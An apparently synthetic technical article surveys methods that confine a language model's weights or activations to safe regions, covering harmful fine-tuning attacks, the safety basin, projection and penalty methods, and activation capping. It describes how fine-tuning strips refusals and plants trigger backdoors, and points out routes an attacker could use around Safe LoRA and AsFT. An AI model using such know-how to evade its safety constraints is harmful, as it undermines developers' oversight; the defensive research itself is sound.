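# Restricting a Language Model's Weights and Activations to Safe Regions

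## What it means to keep a model's internals within safe limits

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually try to make such a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Some researchers instead set limits on the numbers that make up the model (its weights) or the numbers it computes while it runs (its activations). They hope that a model whose internals stay within those limits will also behave safely. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models tested are far smaller than the frontier systems of late 2026, many with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to systems many times their size.

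### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The symbol θ stands for all of a model's weights together, and W for a single matrix of them. One can picture a model with 7 billion weights as a point in a space with 7 billion dimensions, called its parameter space, and training as a path through that space. Activations, written h, are the numbers that the model computes from a particular input, layer by layer, so they change with the prompt.

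Most language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers adds to a running vector h for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear transformation of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream, so a change at one layer reaches every later layer unless a layer along the way cancels it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the stream together with every matrix that acts on it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to limit how far h extends along a chosen direction v (the dot product v·h, where v has length one) than to limit a single coordinate.

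Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It moves the weights from θ to θ + u, where u is the update. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. This product has low rank, so it can act along only a few directions. In GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288, and at rank four the file that stores the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, adding BA to W₀ gives an ordinary weight matrix again. LoRA therefore already restricts where the weights may go, though Hu and colleagues chose it to save memory, and it does not limit the size of the addition.

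### Safe regions, and what they apply to

In its barest form the idea is a set S and a rule that θ, or h, must stay in S. The set earns the name "safe" from some test. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give a formal version for weights. Let φ be a score for which lower is better, and δ the worst average score one will accept. A safe region is then a connected set T in parameter space that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

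for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over inputs x and correct answers y. In their experiments φ is one minus the accuracy on a task, so δ = 0.1 would mean that every model in the region answers at least 90% of the questions correctly on average. The current model has to pass the test itself, or no such region exists. If it does pass, the set {θ}, which contains only the current weights, always qualifies, and it forbids any change at all. A region is useful only if it has room in it, and a larger region can only improve the best result that later training may reach.

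The definition also depends on how well φ measures safety. If φ counts refusals on one list of harmful prompts, the resulting region is safe for prompts like those, but not necessarily for others. The condition "for every θ′ in T" is hard to verify. A proof that every point in T passes is called a certificate. Without one, researchers test some points and assume that the others pass too.

The safe region for activations can be a polytope, a shape with flat sides. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes a method that computes features z from an activation h and learns K inequalities of the form aₖ·z ≤ cₖ. The method classifies the activation as safe if z satisfies all K inequalities and unsafe otherwise. It does not change the language model's weights.

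A rule can restrict a model's weights, the update to those weights, or its activations. A limit on the weights requires θ to lie in a set S, wherever training started. A limit on the update requires u to lie in a set U. A limit on the activations requires h(x), at one or more chosen layers, to lie in S for every input x. For a single round of fine-tuning from a known starting point, limits on the weights and on the update can be equivalent, since "no weight may move by more than 0.5" describes a box around the starting point. Over repeated rounds they differ, because ten updates that each respect the 0.5 limit can move a weight by 5 unless the developer measures every change from the original model. An update limit can also restrict direction alone, so that training may not move the weights along certain directions but may move them any distance along others.

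"Safety region" also has another meaning in the literature. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a subset of the weights whose modification directly influences safety behaviour. Depending on the method, the subset consists of single weights, neurons, whole layers or the weights of a LoRA adapter. It identifies which weights matter, whereas the set S defines the values that the weights may take. If a developer freezes the weights in the subset during fine-tuning, the model is restricted to a set S in which those weights are fixed and all the others are free.

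### Hard limits, soft limits and projection

A hard constraint may never be broken. The usual way to enforce one is projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Suppose a model has two weights, each of which may move by at most 0.5, and training produces the update (0.8, −0.2). Only the first number exceeds the limit, so the projected update is (0.5, −0.2).

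The result depends on the shape of the allowed set. If the rule instead limits the length of the update to 0.5, the allowed set is a disc. The proposed update has length 0.82, so projection shrinks both numbers in proportion, to about (0.49, −0.12).

A soft constraint adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. Suppose the penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of the update, and the training loss is lowest at (0.8, −0.2) and rises as half the squared distance from there. The sum of the two is lowest at (0.8, −0.2) divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.25 that gives (0.64, −0.16), which still breaks the limit of 0.5. Raising λ to 0.6 brings the first weight down to 0.5, but it also shrinks the second to −0.125, though the second was already within the limit. If the training loss were steeper, the same λ would leave the first weight above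 0.5.

In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) compared hard limits on how far weights can move with penalties for moving them, using image networks. They set a maximum distance γ between each layer's fine-tuned and original weights, and after every training step they projected any layer that had exceeded it back to distance γ. Projection gave better accuracy than penalties and stronger assurance that the weights stayed within the limit. They aimed to improve accuracy on the new task, not safety. A hard constraint ensures that the weights stay within a chosen region, but showing that the models in that region are safe requires separate evidence.

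### How weight edits and activation edits are related

Limits on weights and limits on activations look like different things, but some edits of one kind are exactly edits of the other. Take a layer that computes h = Wz + b from its input z, where b is a fixed vector called the bias. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to h while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way or another. Adding mv, a multiple of the direction v, gives Wz + (b + mv), which is the same layer with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula on this basis:

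h = (W + m₁ΔW)z + (b + m₂Δb).

Steering changes only b, whereas standard LoRA changes only W, and the amount it adds to the activations, ΔWz, varies with the input. In the simplest case, ΔW has rank one and equals caᵀ for some vectors c and a, so LoRA adds the direction c, as steering would, with strength a·z. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore treats a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

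Removing a direction also has an exact counterpart in the weights. Subtracting v(v·h) from h deletes the part that lies along v and leaves (I − vvᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. Since W produces h, replacing W once with (I − vvᵀ)W, and multiplying any bias by the same matrix, gives the same result. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, apply this to every matrix that adds to the residual stream, typically the token embedding, the output matrix of attention, and the last matrix of the feed-forward part of each layer. They also remark that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. This is true of the matrices, so a model without bias terms would need them added before it could store a steering vector.

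Activation capping changes a layer's output h only when v·h passes a set limit. No fixed edit to the layer's weights W and bias b can reproduce this. However they are edited, the layer still computes a linear map plus a constant, which takes evenly spaced inputs to evenly spaced outputs. A cap does not. Suppose three evenly spaced inputs give v·h the values 1, 3 and 5. A cap with an upper limit of 2 turns these into 1, 2 and 2. A developer who wants a cap must therefore run extra code at every step or train the whole network, which is not linear, to approximate the same behaviour.

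Steering comes closer to fine-tuning when the added vector depends on h instead of being constant. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, used a learned function of h to produce the vector. On average across tasks and models, their method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. They also show that fine-tuning the output matrix of a feed-forward block changes only what the block adds to the stream, while steering after the block changes this addition together with what the stream already carried. A limit on activations therefore does not, in general, allow the same set of models as a limit on weights.

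### Who attacks, and who enforces the limit

Every one of these limits needs somebody to enforce it, and who that can be depends on what an attacker has access to.

The weakest attacker can only write prompts. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), this attacker sends text through an interface, reads the answer and tries again, without access to the weights, gradients or activations. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Because the provider runs the model, it can apply an activation limit to every token. A limit on how far the weights may move has no effect at this stage, because prompts don't change the weights. It is an open question whether the finished weights or the activation limit can withstand prompts that nobody tried beforehand.

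Another attacker submits training data to a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers. *Antibody* (2026) assumes the provider fully controls fine-tuning and can freeze weights, add penalties or project after each step, while the customer controls only the dataset. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, allows any share of the data to be harmful, including none, and counts people who collected harmful examples by accident. In the setting of *Surgery* (2026), the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can also keep limiting its activations, which it could not do after handing over the weights.

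An attacker may also hold the weights, by downloading an open model or stealing a closed one. *TamperBench* (2026) assumes full access to weights and internal representations, and looks for the worst damage across many attacks and settings. The attacker succeeds if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. The defender cannot enforce limits on this attacker, who can delete the code that caps activations and has no reason to project updates back into the safe region. The forum post *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* assumes that the defender has no access after release or theft. The defender can then only choose starting weights that make training towards harm impossible, hard or expensive. Encryption might one day restore enforcement by letting a model run or change only after an authorised decryption step, but *Frontier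 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree on whether a safe region exists. Li and colleagues argue that a safety region should meet three conditions: altering it changes safety behaviour, altering it does not affect other abilities, and different safety datasets lead to the same region. Earlier work had checked the first two to some extent. When Li and colleagues tested the third, the regions they found with different datasets had only low to moderate overlap. They leave open whether no well-defined region exists or current methods cannot find it. Their work concerns subsets of the weights, so it does not settle whether a usable region exists among the activations.

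Researchers also disagree about how much these limits reduce a model's usefulness, since a limit tight enough to exclude harmful behaviour may also exclude useful behaviour. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight edits, LoRA and steering on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. Utility, the ability to produce a coherent answer that fits the task, was generally highest with almost no intervention and fell in much the same way for all three methods as the intervention grew stronger. They suggest that a strong intervention moves activations away from the region where the later layers learned to work. A cap leaves activations below its limit unchanged, so it may reduce utility less, but that depends on how often harmless text produces activations above the limit.

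The hardest disagreement is over whether a limit on a model's internals still ensures safe behaviour when someone tries to get around it. Glass and colleagues removed or weakened the direction for refusal in the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the rate to 61%, although they estimate that only about 0.1% of the training data were refusals. Across all their runs, fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models were refusing through a different mechanism. Fine-tuning restored safe behaviour in this experiment, but an attacker would look for the reverse, a model that has stopped refusing while its internals still meet the limits.

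## Restricting how the weights may change during fine-tuning

One reason to limit weight changes is that fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on about 50,000 general instructions that contained no harmful examples. This raised the model's attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that it answers without any phrase of refusal, from 3% to 87%. Many of the answers were mild. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave them an average harmfulness of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, up from 1.06 before the training. Harmful data can remove refusals with far fewer examples. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and six gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights)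 raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Supporters of weight limits reason that the model was safe before fine-tuning, so only the update u can have made it unsafe. If the provider allows only updates that leave refusals intact, it doesn't have to inspect the customer's data or guess their intentions. A model with billions of weights can learn a task in many ways, so ruling out the dangerous ones should reduce accuracy only slightly.

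Fine-tuning on harmless tasks does not always make a model less safe, though. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on benign tasks with checkable answers. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first one or two epochs (passes through the data) and then rarer. After five epochs, the two largest models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest was less safe on average. How much safety loss a limit on weight changes has to prevent therefore depends on the model, the task and when training stops.

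### The safety basin

If there is a region of safe weights around an aligned model, one can look for its edge by moving the weights and testing the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a random direction d and measured

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂),

where S is the attack success rate and α sets how far the weights move. For each layer i they rescaled the direction to d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖)·‖θᵢ‖, so that α = 0.1 moves every layer by a tenth of its own length. At each point they put 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test list, to the altered model and counted the answers that contained no phrase of refusal.

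The models refused as reliably as before when their weights stayed close to the original values. Beyond a certain distance, the attack success rate rose almost all at once. The output was still fluent there, so the rise was not simply due to gibberish being counted as compliance. Accuracy on questions about mathematics, history and policy was highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance. Peng and colleagues named the region where refusals stayed reliable the "safety basin" and found that it was wider in a larger model.

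They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. Ten examples raised the attack success rate to 85% on all 520 AdvBench requests, and 100 examples raised it to 95%. When they plotted the weights after each epoch, the weights had moved out of the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the weights stayed inside and the attack success rate was 0.2%. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the weights stay within the basin.

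This does not yet give a provider a boundary to enforce. Peng and colleagues sampled points along a few lines, so their results do not guarantee safety in the space between them. Random directions are also a poor guide to training because, as the paper points out, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning follows. Peng and colleagues therefore had to plot that path along the straight line from its start to its end. A model may stay safe after a large random change to its weights but become unsafe after a much smaller change in the direction that harmful data push them.

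### Movement along and across the alignment update

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the width of the basin depends on direction. It used the alignment update as its reference direction. This update is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no safety training. The paper compared moving the weights in this direction with moving them in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful data takes.

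Llama-2 stayed safe with weight changes of up to 0.129 along the alignment update but only 0.0099 in the harmful direction, in relative units, a ratio of 13 to 1. The ratio was about 44 to 1 for Alibaba's Qwen-2 and about 67 to 1 for Google's Gemma-2, both open models. Yang and colleagues therefore describe a "narrow safety basin" that is long in the alignment direction and thin across it.

Yang and colleagues also report that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment update. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.0006 for harmful updates, against 0.0085 for random directions, and Yang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that alignment has given the space a special structure. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly any two updates in so large a space are close to perpendicular. A formula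 that Peng and colleagues use, √(2/πn), gives an expected cosine of about 0.00001 for two random directions among 7 billion weights, far below both figures. The measured tolerances are better evidence for the narrow basin, though they compare the alignment direction only with harmful directions and leave most of the perpendicular space untested.

### Projecting the update after training

Safe LoRA, the method of Hsu and colleagues, uses the alignment update to correct a LoRA adapter after training has finished. For each layer it takes the matrix V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, usually from the published chat and base models, and forms

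Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Multiplying an update ΔW by Ĉ projects it onto the space that the columns of V span. The method computes the cosine between ΔW and ĈΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. It replaces ΔW with ĈΔW in a layer only if that layer's cosine is below a threshold τ.

Suppose V has a single column, (0.6, 0.8), and training produces the update (1, 0). Since V has length one, Ĉ is VVᵀ, with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the projected update is (0.36, 0.48). Its length is 0.6, and its cosine with (1, 0) is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. With τ = 0.7, the rule replaces (1, 0) with (0.36, 0.48). With τ = 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, the rule keeps all of (1, 0), including the part (0.64, −0.48) that is perpendicular to the alignment update. The update (1, −0.5) has a cosine of 0.18 with its projection, so the rule would replace it with (0.12, 0.16) even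 at τ = 0.35.

The rule does not distinguish updates towards the base model from updates away from it. The update (−0.6, −0.8) points directly towards the base model, but projection leaves it unchanged, so its cosine is 1 and it passes any threshold. Returning to the base model would be unsafe, since Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of their test prompts. The cosines that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that harmful fine-tuning does not move the weights in this direction by itself, but an attacker who knew the rule could do so deliberately. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to their method because it is public.

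A second difficulty appears when V is a full matrix instead of one column. The query and value matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. If a square V is invertible, then (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

If V is invertible, the projection changes nothing, every cosine is 1, and the threshold never takes effect. If V is not invertible, neither is VᵀV, and the formula is undefined. Yet the exact version did restrain the model in the experiments, where average harmfulness after training on entirely harmful data was 1.18 with it and 4.66 without it. The computation must therefore have differed from the formula, perhaps through rounding or a substitute for the inverse.

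Hsu and colleagues also give a version that is about 250 times faster to compute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It did slightly better than the exact version on both safety and answer quality. Its effect depends on the size of V, so it is not strictly a projection. If the column in the example were (0.06, 0.08), the exact formula would still turn (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), but the fast one would give (0.036, 0.048). If alignment changed a layer only slightly, the fast version can remove nearly the whole update.

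That may explain part of its success on wholly harmful data, where Hsu and colleagues corrected every adapted layer. The corrected model scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 out of 10 for answer quality, compared with 1.058 and 6.31 before any fine-tuning. One would expect such similar scores if the correction had largely undone the training, which is a good outcome when the data contain nothing worth learning.

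Hsu and colleagues also ran a harder test with mixed data, training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. In Llama-2, they corrected only seven layers, about 11% of the total. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 9%, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed corrections to about 35% of its layers, and its attack success rate fell from 21% to 10%. Correcting more layers generally reduced performance on the task, so the choice of τ matters, and it does not carry over from one model to another. *SafeMERGE*, a 2025 paper on a related method, searched for a suitable τ between 0.1 and 1.0 across four families of models.

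For Qwen-2, *SafeMERGE* (2025) also built V using a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were the same, and the main difference was in the scale of τ.

### Penalising movement across the alignment update

Yang and colleagues object that correcting some layers after training and leaving others alone disrupts features that the layers learned together. AsFT, their own method, applies a soft constraint during training instead. It minimises

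L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖,

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and C projects onto the alignment direction. For the update (1, 0) in the earlier example, the penalised part is (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8.

To check that the direction mattered, Yang and colleagues reversed the rule and penalised movement along the alignment update. The harmful score, which is the share of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, stayed high at every penalty strength λ. When they penalised perpendicular movement, the score fell as λ grew. Accuracy held up for λ between 0.1 and 10 and dropped beyond that.

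In the main tests of AsFT, 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. On a news-sorting task, the average harmful score across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters was 43.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.6% after AsFT, while accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.8%. Llama-3-8B had the highest harmful score under AsFT, at 15.2%. With 20% harmful data, Llama-2's harmful score was 6.0% under AsFT and 20.0% under Safe LoRA.

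AsFT shares two weaknesses with Safe LoRA. An update that moves the weights straight back to the base model is not penalized, because it has no perpendicular part. Also, Yang and colleagues write C with the same formula as Ĉ, so if the alignment update were an invertible square matrix, I − C would be zero and the penalty would vanish. The formula does restrict fine-tuning if the alignment update is treated as a single long vector.

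### Leaving the response to harmful prompts unchanged

A provider can also identify dangerous changes from the activations that harmful prompts produce. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) feed several hundred harmful prompts to the aligned model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then find the null space of these inputs, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero span this space. If Q has those eigenvectors as its columns, the matrix P = QQᵀ keeps the part of an input that lies in the null space and removes the rest.

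Their method, GuardSpace, places P in front of the LoRA adapter, so that the layer computes

(W′ + BAP)x,

where W′ is a frozen matrix. For every recorded input, Px = 0, and the adapter contributes nothing whatever values B and A take. If all the recorded inputs lay along (0.6, 0.8), for instance, the adapter could respond only to the component of an input along (0.8, −0.6). This is a hard constraint on the update.

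The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. For other harmful prompts, the method relies on their activations lying in much the same directions as the recorded ones, which depends on the sample. With 120 prompts the harmful score was 24.8%, and with more than about 220 it settled at 4% to 6%. But once there are more recorded vectors than input dimensions, they may span the whole space and leave no exact null space. A practical version therefore has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

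GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the components of W that matter least for harmful prompts, instead of from zero. An experiment tested this starting point and the projection P separately by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with 10% harmful data mixed in. Nearly all the protection came from the projection. The full method had a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 5.2% without the special starting point, 52.0% without P, and 56.0% for ordinary LoRA.

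On the same task, GuardSpace reduced the score from 30.0% to 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B, but also lowered accuracy by one point. For Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the score from 50.0% to 2.8%. Gemma solved 77% of the problems before fine-tuning and about 70% after it, with or without GuardSpace, so the training did not help that model.

### Freezing weights, and changing coordinates first

The simplest hard constraint is to freeze the weights that seem to matter for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested this by fine-tuning a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on a benign task. The average attack success rate across plain harmful requests and three automated jailbreak methods was 53.8% with no weights frozen, 34.0% with 10% frozen, and still 18.4% with half frozen.

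They argue that safety information is spread over many individual weights, so training the unfrozen weights still disturbs it. Suppose one output of a layer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and harmful prompts produce the input (0.6, 0.8). The output is then 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Freezing w₁ does not preserve this output, because w₂ can still change. But the same two weights can be described by a = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ and b = 0.8w₁ − 0.6w₂. If a is frozen, the output for the harmful input stays exactly the same, and b can still change to fit the new task.

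Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole layers. It collects a layer's input activations H on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals, and decomposes HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions in order of importance. The weights in the new coordinates are W̃ = WU. The method then computes the gradient of the loss on the safety data with respect to each entry of W̃, freezes the entries with the largest gradients, typically the top 10%, and trains the rest. This restriction is less strict than GuardSpace's, which prevents the adapter from acting on any recorded direction.

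Freezing 10% of the weights in the new coordinates reduced the 53.8% to 14.7%, a better result than freezing half the weights in the old ones. The advantage was smaller in a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat with benign GSM8K data. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 20.8% and an accuracy of 41.2%. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates gave 9.2% and 40.4%, and WSR-Tune gave 6.9% and 39.0%. Most of the safety gain came from choosing weights by their gradients. Changing the coordinates lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points.

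The share of frozen entries made surprisingly little difference. With only 1% frozen, the rate was 6.8%. This could be because a few coefficients account for most of the safety behaviour or, less interestingly, because training in rotated coordinates changes what the optimiser learns even when nothing is frozen.

The results varied in larger and newer models. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the rate fell from 10.0% to 1.4% and accuracy rose by almost four points. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%, since it was already low after ordinary fine-tuning.

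### Constraining the first words of the answer

Qi and colleagues restrict the model's outputs during fine-tuning rather than its weights. They argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Harmful fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. If those probabilities stay near their original values, the model should still refuse harmful requests.

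For the token y at position t of a training answer, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the aligned model. The loss for that token is

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log r),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. Its gradient equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ(−βₜ log r). At the start r = 1 and this factor is 1, so training begins as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was under the aligned model, the factor shrinks.

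Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely. With β = 2, the factor that scales the token's gradient is about 0.02, so further learning on that token nearly stops. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.89, and learning slows only slightly. The constraint is soft, so the weights can still move anywhere. It acts only on tokens in the fine-tuning data, so refusals to other prompts benefit indirectly, if at all.

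After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT had an attack success rate of 81.6% with the ordinary loss and 1.9% with the constrained one. Qi and colleagues also trained models to give harmful answers only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. For Llama-2, the constraint reduced the success rate of this back door on triggered prompts from 90.9% to 10.9%. A later paper, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), chooses which tokens to constrain by their identity instead of their position. It constrains the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models on harmful questions.

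### Comparing the reported results

All five methods have results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from ordinary fine-tuning and the second from fine-tuning with the limit.

| Source and type of limit | Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues: projection after training | Wholly harmful (100 examples) | 95.8% → 3.0% | Answer quality 4.5 → 6.3 out of 10 |
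| Same | Contaminated (1,000 summaries, 100 harmful examples) | 45.5% → 8.8% | Summary score 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Same | Benign (general instructions) | 86.7% → 6.7% | Answer quality 5.1 → 5.6 out of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues: penalty | Contaminated (GSM8K, 10% harmful) | 56.0% → 14.4% | Accuracy 23.8% → 26.0% |
| Same | Benign (news sorting) | 2.4% → 1.6% | Accuracy 82.9% → 83.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues: null space | Contaminated (GSM8K, 10% harmful) | 56.0% → 3.6% | Accuracy 23.8% → 28.0% |
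| Same | Benign (GSM8K) | 8.8% → 2.8% | Accuracy 24.6% → 26.0% |
| Kim and colleagues: freezing in new coordinates | Benign (GSM8K) | 20.8% → 6.9% | Accuracy 41.2% → 39.0% |
| Qi and colleagues: first tokens | Wholly harmful (100 examples) | 88.9% → 4.6% | Not reported |
| Same | Benign (GSM8K) | 3.3% → 2.0% | Accuracy 41.7% → 37.4% |

Every limit reduced unsafe answers, often by a large factor, but the rows can't be ranked against each other because the papers measured safety differently. Hsu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues counted answers without a refusal phrase as unsafe, Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used a classifier, and Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as judge. Kim and colleagues also included jailbreak prompts. As a result, ordinary fine-tuning on benign GSM8K data appears to leave anywhere from 3.3% to 20.8% of answers unsafe. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues,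 ordinary fine-tuning did little damage to safety, and the constraint reduced unsafe answers by 1.3 points while lowering accuracy by 4.3 points.

Methods also tend to do worse when other groups test them. Safe LoRA left 36.0% of answers unsafe when Yang and colleagues ran it on contaminated GSM8K data. AsFT did not reduce GSM8K accuracy in its own paper, but when Kim and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy was 19.7%, less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. They found no such loss on Qwen-2.5-7B. These reruns are not neutral tests, because each comes from a group with a competing method and uses that group's training settings, but they do show that the accuracy lost by restricting the weights can vary greatly with the setup.

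Safety scores can be misleading after benign training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered harmful prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Counting refusal phrases would also misclassify them, since a lone letter contains none. A limit on weight changes that only kept the model writing full sentences would then appear to improve safety. Training a model to sort news also teaches it to give very short answers, so some of the harm reported on that task may come from the same scoring error.

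## Restricting activations while the model runs

Unlike limits on weight changes, limits on activations can respond when a conversation causes a model to behave badly. They need no retraining, and in principle they act only when activations leave their normal range.

The provider can also measure how close a conversation's activations come to the limit, and tighten or remove the limit by changing one number. This requires finding a direction in activation space along which safe and unsafe behaviour differ.

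### Steering vectors

The usual way to find such a direction is to take a difference of means. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, run a model on texts from one category of harm, such as criminal planning, and on harmless texts. For each text they average the activations over all tokens. The steering vector is then

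ω = (mean activation on safe texts) − (mean activation on unsafe texts).

If the activations average (2, 3) on the safe texts and (1.4, 2.2) on the unsafe ones, the steering vector is the difference, (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting removes what the two sets have in common but keeps differences unrelated to safety, so if the unsafe texts happen to be shorter, the vector partly reflects length.

While the model writes, Ghosh and colleagues add a multiple of ω to the activations at every token. For questions about physical harm, this reduced the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B from 80% to zero. But the answers also became less helpful and less coherent. On a scoring model's scale of about 0 to 4, helpfulness fell from 1.07 to 0.50 and coherence from 2.93 to 1.95. When the harmless comparison texts were general instructions instead of counterparts to the harmful questions, the method again removed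 all the unsafe answers, and coherence fell only from 2.98 to 2.52.

A constant push also changes answers that were already fine. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a vector for the concept "pear", which puts pears into the answer whatever the prompt is about. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looked for the strongest push that keeps the loss of ability within a set limit. The usable range depended on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model, so a provider can't assume that a strength that works in one case will work in another.

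A constant push also doesn't guarantee where the activations end up. Suppose the activations at two tokens have components of 0.2 and 2.2 along v, and the provider wants at least 1.5. A push of 0.5 raises them to 0.7 and 2.7, so the first is still too low and the second has changed even though it was already high enough. A lower limit of 1.5 raises the first to 1.5 and leaves the second at 2.2.

### How activation capping works

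Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced a limit of this kind under the name activation capping. At a chosen layer, they replace the activation h by

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product of h with the direction v, and τ is the limit. If the dot product is at least τ, the minimum is zero and h stays as it was. If it is lower, the minimum is a negative number equal to the shortfall, and subtracting it adds just enough of v to bring the component up to τ.

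If v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (−1, 2) and τ = 1.5, the dot product of h and v is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, which is 0.5 below τ. The formula adds 0.5v = (0.3, 0.4) to h, giving (−0.7, 2.4), whose dot product with v is 1.5.

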